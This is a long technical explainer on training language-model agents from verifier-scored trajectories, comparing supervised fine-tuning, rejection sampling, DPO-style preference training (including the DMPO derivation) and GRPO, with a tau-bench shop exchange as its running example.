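# Preference Training on Verifier-Scored Agent Trajectories, and When It Beats Supervised Fine-Tuning

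## Agents, verifiers and the ways to train on their results

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. At first that job was mostly to give one good reply to one prompt, but a language-model agent works on a task over many turns. At each turn the model writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a shop's order system, and the result is added to the text the model uses for its next turn.

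Many such tasks have an outcome that a program can check. A unit test can show whether the agent repaired the code, and a comparison of databases can show whether it booked the right flight. One way to use these results is preference training, in which developers pair a better piece of behaviour with a worse one and train the model to favour the better. The older and simpler way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the actions in good examples only. Failed attempts are available anyway, but it is not obvious whether, or under what conditions, training on them helps.

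### One task, from request to final check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop. The agent has a policy document and tools that read and change the shop's database, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order and wants to exchange his keyboard for one with clicky switches and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The policy says that the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to collect every item to be exchanged before calling it.

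Yao and colleagues reproduce a failed run of fourteen actions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent identifies the customer, Rossi, by his name and postcode, fetches the order, looks up the keyboards and reports that no full-size clicky model with coloured lighting is available. Rossi settles for one without a backlight and confirms. In its eighth action, the agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the right model, gets his confirmation and calls the tool again, but it returns "Error: non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". The agent passes the case to a human.

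An *action* is what the model produces in one turn, here a message to Rossi or a tool call. An *observation* is what the environment sends back, either the tool's output or Rossi's next message. The *state* is all the text available to the model at a given turn. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the task instruction and prompt at the start, with each later action and observation appended. The *trajectory* is the full record of the actions and observations in one attempt, in order.

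The shop's database also has a state, which the agent sees only through its tools. For this reason, *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes agent tasks as partially observable. Two conversations may leave the database with identical contents but put the model in different states, because the model chooses its next action from the text alone.

The final check uses an annotation that the agent never sees. For Rossi's task, the annotation lists a single exchange call with both items. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one this call would have produced. They differ, so the run scores 0.

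That zero applies to all fourteen actions, though most of them were good. A human reader can trace the failure to the eighth action, after which no further call could complete the second exchange. Arguably the failure began with the seventh, where the agent asked Rossi to confirm the keyboard exchange without first checking, as the policy requires, that he had named everything he wanted to exchange. *Credit assignment* means working out which actions caused a success or a failure, and a check on the final database doesn't directly help with it.

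### Programs, people and models as graders

An *executable verifier* is a program that runs on the trajectory, or on the final state of the environment, and returns pass, fail or a score. The τ-bench verifier multiplies two yes-or-no checks, one for whether the database matches the goal and one for whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds assertion functions, which are small tests of the final state, such as whether the customer's phone service is connected. Other verifiers return a fraction. In ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments that Shi and colleagues use, the score depends on how many subgoals the agent reaches.

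A person who reads the trajectory can judge far more than this, but slowly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), three data scientists needed about 20 minutes for each τ-bench trajectory, even though they were only reviewing errors that a model had already flagged. A language model judge is much quicker and needs no separate program for each task, but it can be wrong. The *Counsel* annotators agreed with the strongest judge about the location of an error roughly 88% of the time, but about the reasoning only 65% of the time.

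A database comparison returns the same answer every time, but it moves the human work to an earlier stage. Yao and colleagues had to rewrite each customer's instructions until the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one outcome, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities.

The program checks less than most people would mean by success. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could breach the policy by processing a return without asking for the customer's consent, and still pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that an end-state check also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Verifiers make plain mistakes too. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) found that, on 1,302 web-agent trajectories, rule-based programs recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successes. However, experts upheld 83.8%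 of the programs' passes, compared with less than 70% of any model judge's.

### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning starts from trajectories that somebody trusts, usually those of an expert: a person, a stronger model or a scripted solver. Its loss, in the multi-turn form that *Agent Q* (2024) gives, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

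Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of trajectories, $\tau$ is one of them, $T$ is its number of actions, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The loss falls as the recorded actions become more probable. The sum covers only actions because Song and colleagues mask the task description and the observations, so that the model learns to act in the shop rather than to predict the shop's replies. The formula does not use the verifier, though developers may well have used one to vet the expert.

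Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps the loss and changes $\mathcal{D}$. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) developed it for school mathematics in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sample many solutions to each question from their SFT model, keep those with the right answer, and drop solutions that repeat the same list of equations. They then add the rest to the original training set and fine-tune the pre-trained model on the enlarged set. For an agent, trajectories replace solutions and the verifier replaces the answer check.

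Practice varies in ways that can affect a comparison. Song and colleagues add the passing trajectories to the expert ones, whereas the recommendation paper *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) samples eight responses per prompt and keeps only the first that passes, if any. The abbreviation RFT is also ambiguous. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use it for reinforcement fine-tuning, a much broader class that includes preference training.

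Preference training needs *preference pairs*, each made up of a chosen and a rejected piece of behaviour for the same task (two whole trajectories, say) or the same state (two possible next actions). The usual loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It measures how far training has shifted the probabilities of the chosen and rejected items relative to a frozen reference copy of the model, normally the SFT model. The loss depends only on the gap between these two shifts and falls as the gap widens, so it can fall because the chosen item became more probable or because the rejected one became less probable. Song and colleagues' Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) applies DPO to pairs of whole trajectories. Shi and colleagues' Direct Multi-turn Preference Optimization (DMPO) adds a discount factor that gives early turns more weight.

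Everything so far can run from a fixed file of trajectories. *Online reinforcement learning* keeps producing new ones: the current model attempts some tasks, the verifier scores the attempts, an update changes the model, and the changed model makes the next attempts. Trajectories from the model in training are *on-policy data*. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of attempts at one task and gives attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage

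$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. *DeepSeekMath* classes RFT and DPO as offline because both use samples from the initial SFT model. The distinction between offline and online methods is not sharp, though, since Song and colleagues can run ETO in rounds, collecting new failures from the latest model each time, and *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version of RFT that samples from the model as it changes.

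### Eight attempts, three passes

Suppose an SFT model attempts Rossi's exchange eight times. Attempts 2, 5 and 7 pass, and the other five fail. The developers also have one expert trajectory for the task.

| Training | What it uses | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert trajectories | The expert trajectory | All eight attempts |
| RFT | Attempts 2, 5 and 7 | The five failures |
| Preference training, model's own passes as chosen | All eight attempts, in up to 3 × 5 = 15 pairs | Nothing, unless developers limit the number of pairs |
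| Preference training, expert as chosen | The expert trajectory against each failure, 5 pairs | Attempts 2, 5 and 7 |
| Online reinforcement learning (GRPO) | All eight, passes at +1.29 and failures at −0.77 | Nothing at this update; new attempts replace all eight later |

The mean score is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so GRPO gives a pass a weight of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29 and a failure a weight of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. When the only score comes at the end, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an attempt the same weight, which it calls the advantage. If the agent checked Rossi's identity correctly but the attempt failed, the tokens for the identity check therefore also get −0.77.

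The row with the expert's run as the chosen side follows the rule of Song and colleagues. They compare the model's run with the expert's, form a pair if the scores differ, and drop the case if both succeeded. They sample one run per task, while the table applies the rule to eight. Under this rule, preference training uses the five attempts that RFT discards and ignores the three it keeps. A comparison of the two methods is therefore partly a comparison of different data, even when the result is presented as a comparison of losses.

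If all eight attempts fail, RFT has no examples to train on, and GRPO has no signal because every attempt in the group scores the same. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics, filters out such groups. Pairing each failed attempt with the expert trajectory still gives eight pairs. If all eight attempts pass, RFT has eight examples, but there are no failures to pair with the expert and GRPO again has no signal.

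### What "beats SFT" can mean

Given a starting model, a set of training tasks and a verifier, does training on preference pairs produce an agent that does better on new tasks than supervised training would? "Better" usually means a higher average score, but other measures exist, such as pass^k, which Yao and colleagues propose as the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent passes three of eight attempts at a task, its average is 37.5%, but its estimated pass^2 is 3/28, or about 11%. A method could improve one of these measures much more than the other.

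The larger ambiguity is in what "supervised training" means. In the simplest comparison, it means expert imitation, and the preference-trained agent is compared with the SFT model from which its training began. An improvement over that model helps anyone who already has one decide whether to train it further. It gives little evidence of why the score rose, because the preference-trained agent also had extra updates and the verifier's results, and imitating its own successes might have worked as well.

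Comparing preference training with RFT on the same verifier results is a harder test. Both methods start from the same eight attempts, three of which passed, so the comparison tests whether the five failures add anything. Even this comparison is rarely exact, because RFT's three examples and preference training's fifteen pairs are different amounts of training. If the chosen side includes an expert trajectory, preference training also gets material that RFT on the model's own runs may lack.

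Another comparison is with further SFT given equal resources. Developers could put the resources used to sample eight attempts per task, run the environment and compute the reference model's probabilities into more expert trajectories or longer supervised training instead. The comparison needs a common unit of cost, and the choice of unit matters because expert trajectories may be cheap where a stronger model generates them and very expensive where a specialist has to write each one.

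A study may answer only one of these questions. For example, Song and colleagues compare ETO with both SFT and RFT, but their baselines don't include an SFT model with a budget increased to match ETO's.

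## How the preference loss is extended from one turn to many

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for a model that gives one reply to one prompt. An agent takes many actions, and two attempts at the same task soon lead to different states. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation fails once the states differ, and they designed DMPO to fix it. Other researchers have derived the ordinary DPO loss, summed over turns, for whole trajectories without this change. The disagreement is about one normalising term in the derivation.

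### One prompt and one reply

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a reply and $r(x,y)$ the reward for that reply. Training should raise the reward without moving the model far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies from the new model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

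$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward, then divides by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Estimating $Z(x)$ for a language model takes a lot of compute because it is a sum over every possible reply.

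Suppose an agent in the online shop has only two replies to a customer like Rossi, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Reply A asks whether he wants to exchange anything else and earns a reward of 1. Reply B calls the exchange tool without asking and earns 0. With $\beta=1$, the two factors are $e\approx2.72$ and 1, so $Z$ is 1.86. The new probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

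DPO uses the same formula backwards, to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For A this gives 0.38 + 0.62 = 1, and for B it gives −0.62 + 0.62 = 0.

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns rewards into preferences. It puts the probability that somebody prefers reply $y_w$ (the "win") to reply $y_l$ (the "loss") at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

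$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The training step is larger when the model orders a pair more wrongly, so a pair it already orders correctly by a wide margin has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this scaling, the model can degenerate.

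The Bradley-Terry model was designed for judges whose choices vary. If one trajectory's reward is 1 higher than another's, the model gives it only a 73% chance of being preferred, whereas an executable verifier always ranks a pass above a fail. When the labels never vary, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

### Why the normalising term may not cancel over several turns

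The obvious extension applies the one-turn formula at every turn. The reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is then $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(s_t)$, so a trajectory's total reward includes one normalising term for each state. Two attempts at a task share the starting state $s_0$, so the $Z(s_0)$ term cancels in the difference between their total rewards. Once their actions differ, their states differ too, and the later terms may not cancel.

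We can add a second turn to the example. After A or B, the agent can send only one closing message, and then the verifier returns 1 if it chose A and 0 if it chose B. The task is essentially the same, but the reward comes one turn later. For the closing turn, $\log Z$ is 1 after A and 0 after B, so the entire difference in reward between the two attempts is in the normalising terms, and a loss that dropped them would lose that difference. At the first turn, neither action receives a reward, so the formula leaves both at 0.5.

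Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the constraint has to change. Each state has its own $Z$ as long as the objective penalises changes to the policy (the probabilities of actions in a given state).

### The derivation of DMPO

DMPO replaces the constraint on the policy with one on the *state-action occupancy measure*. This is the share of its time that an agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later turns discounted:

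$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}$$

The turns run from 0 to $T-1$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The denominator makes the shares add up to one. Shi and colleagues borrow the idea from imitation learning, where it serves to limit compounding errors (the way one early mistake leads to more). The new objective is

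$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\left[r(s,a)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\right]$$

It has the same shape as the one-turn objective, so they write down a solution of the same shape, $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$. This $Z$ normalises over all pairs of states and actions at once, rather than over the actions in one state, so it is a single constant. The reward of a pair becomes

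$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

Even a constant doesn't cancel if it appears more times in one trajectory than in the other. The Bradley-Terry model now compares discounted totals, $\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. For a trajectory of $T$ turns, the coefficient of $\beta\log Z$ in this total is $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}=(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, this is 1.5 for two turns and 1.875 for four. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each total by its own coefficient, so that each contains exactly one $\beta\log Z$ and the two cancel.

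What remains is a ratio of occupancy measures, which seems to require knowledge of how the environment behaves. But a state contains its whole history, so an agent can reach it at only one turn and by only one route. The occupancy of a pair is therefore a single product, up to a constant:

$$d^\pi(s_t,a_t)\propto\gamma^t\,P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid s_k)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)$$

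The probabilities $P$ belong to the environment and are the same for both models, so they cancel in the ratio, as does $\gamma^t$. Only the actions are left:

$$\log\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

(In the original paper the product of action probabilities stops at $t-1$. It has to include $a_t$, or the final formula does not follow.)

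The first action's log-ratio appears in the sum for every turn, the second action's in every sum but the first, and the last action's only once. Collecting the terms for the action at turn $t$ gives $\gamma^t+\gamma^{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$, and dividing by the discounted length gives its weight:

$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The DMPO loss is then DPO with a weighted sum on each side, where $\ell^w_t$ and $\ell^l_t$ are the log-ratios of the actions at turn $t$ in the chosen and rejected trajectories:

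$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\ell^w_t-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\ell^l_t\Big)\Big]$$

### What the weights look like

For the second of four actions with $\gamma=0.5$, the weight is $0.5\times(1-0.125)/(1-0.0625)\approx0.467$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight approaches $(T-t)/T$, the share of turns remaining, including the current one.

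| Action | 4 turns, γ = 0.5 | 4 turns, γ near 1 | 2 turns, γ = 0.5 | 2 turns, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (t = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second (t = 1) | 0.467 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Third (t = 2) | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Fourth (t = 3) | 0.067 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Total | 1.733 | 2.5 | 1.333 | 1.5 |

The weights fall even when there is almost no discounting, because an early action affects the occupancy of every state after it. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, DMPO becomes single-turn DPO on the first action.

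*Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes DMPO as a length-normalised form of DPO over trajectories. DMPO does normalise for length in the step that removes $Z$, but its loss still gives longer trajectories more total weight. A four-turn trajectory has 1.3 times the total weight of a two-turn one at $\gamma=0.5$, and almost 1.7 times near $\gamma=1$. In plain trajectory DPO it has twice the weight, because every action counts as 1. When $\gamma$ is small, the total soon levels off as trajectories get longer, since it can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

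In Rossi's failed run of fourteen actions, the eighth action, the exchange call for the keyboard alone, caused the failure. With $\gamma=0.5$ its weight would be about 0.008, while the first action, which did no harm, would have a weight of 1. With $\gamma$ near 1 the call's weight would be about 0.5. Choosing the discount factor therefore means guessing where in a trajectory the important decisions lie. Shi and colleagues tuned it between 0.1 and 0.99.

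### An optimum that no agent can reach

Shi and colleagues concede that the solution for $d^{\pi^*}$ may not be achievable for an arbitrary reward, because each state contains its own history. They call DMPO "a good approximation" and say it optimises the objective precisely in many cases, though they don't specify which cases.

In the two-turn example, the formula gives an occupancy that no policy can produce. With $\gamma$ near 1, the reference model divides its time equally among four pairs: choosing A, choosing B, closing after A and closing after B. Only closing after A earns a reward. The formula multiplies the share of that pair by $e$ and rescales, which gives 0.475 for closing after A and 0.175 for each of the others. But the agent closes after A exactly as often as it chooses A, so these two shares must be equal. The same problem occurs in any task of more than one turn where a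 pass-or-fail reward comes only at the end, as it does with most verifiers, unless the reference model never passes.

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, object to two other steps. One is dividing by length, which DMPO does without justifying it. The division changes the assumption about preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model then compares averages per turn instead of totals. For example, if a four-turn attempt scores 1.0 by completing all its subgoals and a two-turn attempt scores 0.6, the averages with $\gamma$ near 1 are 0.25 and 0.3. The model therefore gives the shorter attempt the higher probability of being preferred, although a verifier that compares totals would always rank the longer one higher.

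Their other objection is that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the total reward. This seems weaker, because the $\gamma^t$ in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio and only the one in the total reward reaches the loss.

Ma and colleagues propose to avoid the length problem by training on segments. They find the turn where a conversation went wrong, sample a better continuation from that point, and compare equally long pieces of the two, so that the same number of $Z$ terms appears on each side. Their final loss gives every turn in the segment the same weight. That doesn't follow from the occupancy measure, however, which would give the turns of a three-turn segment weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 for the same reason that DMPO favours early actions. (Their restatement of DMPO also leaves out the factor $\gamma^t$, which would turn the four weights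 at $\gamma=0.5$ into 1, 0.933, 0.8 and 0.533.)

Their experiments do suggest that unequal segment lengths can harm training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SOTOPIA, a set of social role-plays in which GPT-4o rates how far a character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10. When talking to a copy of itself, the agent scored 7.81 after only imitating expert dialogues. Preference training with three chosen and three rejected turns raised the score to 8.40. With longer chosen segments, the score was 8.07 for five chosen and three rejected turns, and 7.77 for three chosen and one rejected. With longer rejected segments (three rejected turns and one chosen, or five rejected and three chosen), training collapsed and the agent could no longer converse normally.

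Ma and colleagues attribute this to the leftover $Z$. The unequal number of actions on the two sides may also explain the collapse. If the rejected side has three actions and the chosen side has one, making all four less probable by the same factor still widens the gap between the sides, so training can lower the loss while ruining the model. When the chosen side is longer, making every action more probable lowers the loss in the same way, which is much less dangerous. DMPO weakens this effect but does not eliminate it, as the totals in the table show.

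### How the normalising terms can cancel by themselves

The problem in the two-turn example began at the first turn, where the one-turn formula gave A and B equal probability because it used only each action's immediate reward. An agent that plans ahead should also consider what the action leads to. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) starts from this point. It treats each token as an action, but the same argument applies to whole turns.

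Let $V(s)$ be the best value of the KL-constrained objective from state $s$ onwards. If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, then taking $a_t$ is worth $r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})$. Putting this in place of the bare reward turns the one-turn solution into

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the old normalising term, $\beta\log Z(s_t)$, with future rewards included. Each state after the first now occurs twice, once as the destination of one action and once as the starting point of the next, with opposite signs. Adding up the trajectory removes all of these terms. The value after the last action is zero, so only the start remains:

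$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=V(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Two attempts at the same task start from the same state $s_0$, so $V(s_0)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model even if their trajectories differ in length. The result is DPO with an unweighted sum over all actions, which is the loss ETO uses. In the example, $V$ is 0.62 at the start, 1 after A and 0 after B. The optimal first-turn probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, the same as when the reward was immediate.

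In a deterministic environment, $Z$ is not a real obstacle. Shi and colleagues met it because they applied a one-turn solution to a problem with several turns. The rival derivation requires both trajectories to start in the same state and run to the end. If segments stop early, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, the values of their two final states remain, even when the segments are the same length.

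The occupancy constraint doesn't need length normalisation either. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, also constrain the occupancy measure and use discounted totals, but they require the result to be an occupancy that some policy can produce. This requirement adds correction terms (Lagrange multipliers) to the solution. In a deterministic environment, the corrections along a trajectory reduce to one term for the starting state, which again cancels. If an agent's state contains its history, and a finished attempt stays in its final state for ever, their loss gives the action at turn $t$ a weight proportional to $\gamma^t$, whatever the length of the trajectory. For $\gamma=0.5$, the weights over four turns are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, close to DMPO's. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights become equal, as in plain trajectory DPO, whereas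 DMPO's become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over trajectories is the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. If states contain their history and attempts have a fixed length, the divergence between occupancy measures is the same sum with each turn's divergence multiplied by $\phi(t,T)$. DMPO's constraint therefore ties the model to the reference more tightly at early turns than at late ones.

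With a fixed length and a deterministic environment, the values cancel along the trajectory as before, with $\beta\phi(t,T)$ in place of $\beta$. DMPO then optimises its objective exactly, even though its derivation uses an unattainable formula for $d^{\pi^*}$. The argument fails when lengths differ, because $\phi$ depends on the final number of turns, which may be undecided when the agent acts. If DMPO does better than plain trajectory DPO in a deterministic environment, the likely reason is its weighting of turns and lengths, rather than the removal of a term that DPO could not remove.

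Plain trajectory-level DPO is still in use. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies it by splitting the likelihood of a trajectory into the probabilities of its actions, but lists coarse supervision as a limitation. In principle, a model trained on labels for whole trajectories can still learn to judge their parts differently. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-by-token rewards consistent with the preferences. They also inserted two errors, a salary of $250,000 and a management position, into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The tokens with the errors stood out in the implied rewards of a model trained on preferences between such summaries. This example is hand-picked and covers only a single reply. The theorem shows only that the right assignment of rewards exists, and whether training finds it depends on the preference pairs.

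### Deterministic tools and unpredictable customers

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to agents that receive text from outside. Its agents solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and using the output in the next turn. The reward $u$ can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The derivation starts at the last turn and finds the best final action for each possible state. It then uses the values of those states to find the best action one turn earlier, and continues back to the first turn.

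When the observation is random, the agent cannot choose the next state, only the action that leads to it. The value of an action is then an average over the observations that might follow, and the sum along a trajectory gains another part:

$$u=\underbrace{\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{actions}}+\underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{start}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\left(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\right]\right)}_{\text{luck}}$$

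The last part measures how much better or worse the observations turned out than the agent could have expected. If the history fixes each observation, as it usually does when an interpreter runs a given program, this part is zero. The multi-turn DPO loss of Xiong and colleagues then leads to the best policy. It is the same unweighted sum over actions as before. (Their paper prints the chosen and rejected trajectories the wrong way round in this loss, so anyone who copied the formula literally would train the model to prefer failures.)

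In practice, the main change is to mask the tool output, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss, as Song and colleagues do in supervised training. Some earlier work treated everything after the prompt as one reply, including the text that the interpreter returned. The derivation has no term for this text, so Xiong and colleagues mask it and keep it only as context for later actions. They report that training with this loss on repeated rounds of new data produced gains over their supervised models on two sets of mathematics problems.

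Masking doesn't remove the effect of luck. Suppose an agent asks a customer the right question. Half the time the customer mentions the second item, and the attempt is then certain to pass. Otherwise it is certain to fail. The expected value before the answer is 0.5, so luck contributes +0.5 to the attempts that pass and −0.5 to those that fail. A pair with one of each has a reward gap of 1, all due to luck. The difference between the action terms should be zero, but the loss has no luck term, so it still pushes them apart. It makes whatever the agent said after the unhelpful answer less probable, though nothing the agent could have said would have saved the attempt.

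The error depends on how much the environment varies. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. They conclude that when observations are random, the loss is biased and cannot lead to the best policy.

DMPO has the same weakness. Its derivation cancels the transition probabilities, which removes the chance of a helpful answer from the formula, but that answer still affects the score. The solution for $d^{\pi^*}$ even assigns extra probability to states that follow a lucky answer, as if the agent could decide what the customer says. Shi and colleagues formally define the next state as a function of the current state and the action, which would rule out luck, but they then use transition probabilities and refer to dynamic environments.

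For verifier-scored tasks, whether plain trajectory DPO is valid depends on where the observations come from. A code interpreter or a shop database normally returns the same result for the same sequence of calls. But the customer in τ-bench is a language model that may answer the same question differently each time, and a live website can change between two attempts. Ma and colleagues see the same problem in comparing whole conversations, since the better one may have scored higher because of the other speaker. They reduce this effect by starting the better conversation from the turn where the worse one went wrong, though the other speaker can still vary from there on.

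A fuller correction would estimate the luck term. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate network to predict the value of each state, averaging over sampled observations, and using the result to adjust the loss's target gap for each pair. They leave this to future work and note that it would make direct preference training less distinct from classical reinforcement learning. Lang and colleagues do use reinforcement learning, with preferences between whole conversations as the only feedback. They estimate the long-term value of each action and update the policy from those estimates. They prove that in the tabular case (with a separate entry for every state and action) their method converges even when the other speaker is random.

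## How a verifier's results become preference labels

DPO and DMPO train on pairs in which one side is already labeled better than the other. When tasks have an executable verifier, its scores determine which side is better and how many pairs there are.

### What the programs check

For coding agents, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests. A typical task comes from a problem that someone reported on GitHub and someone else later fixed. The agent gets the code and the report, called the issue, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests that came with the original fix then run on the patched code. Some of them failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. The patch scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

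Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that collections of such tasks check the tests only against the original fix. A task is included if the fix passes and the unrepaired code fails. This shows that a patch can pass the tests, but other correct patches may still fail and wrong ones may pass.

A database comparison, as in Rossi's exchange, works best when there is only one correct final state. A more flexible choice is a set of *predicates*, true-or-false tests of single requirements like the assertion functions in τ²-Bench. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, give the example of a flight booking, with separate checks that the booking exists, fits the budget and follows the right route. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, multiply the results of all $J$ predicates for a task:

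$$r(\tau)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}\left[v_j(\tau,e)=1\right]$$

Here $v_j$ is a predicate, $\tau$ is the trajectory and $e$ is the final state of the environment. The score is 0 if any requirement is unmet. Any task whose target already holds at the start is replaced, because an agent could meet that target by doing nothing.

Other programs give partial scores for subgoals. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), one model explores an environment, invents a task and saves the environment's state at useful points. A second model then attempts the task and scores 1 if it reaches the final state. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the saved states that it matched at any moment.

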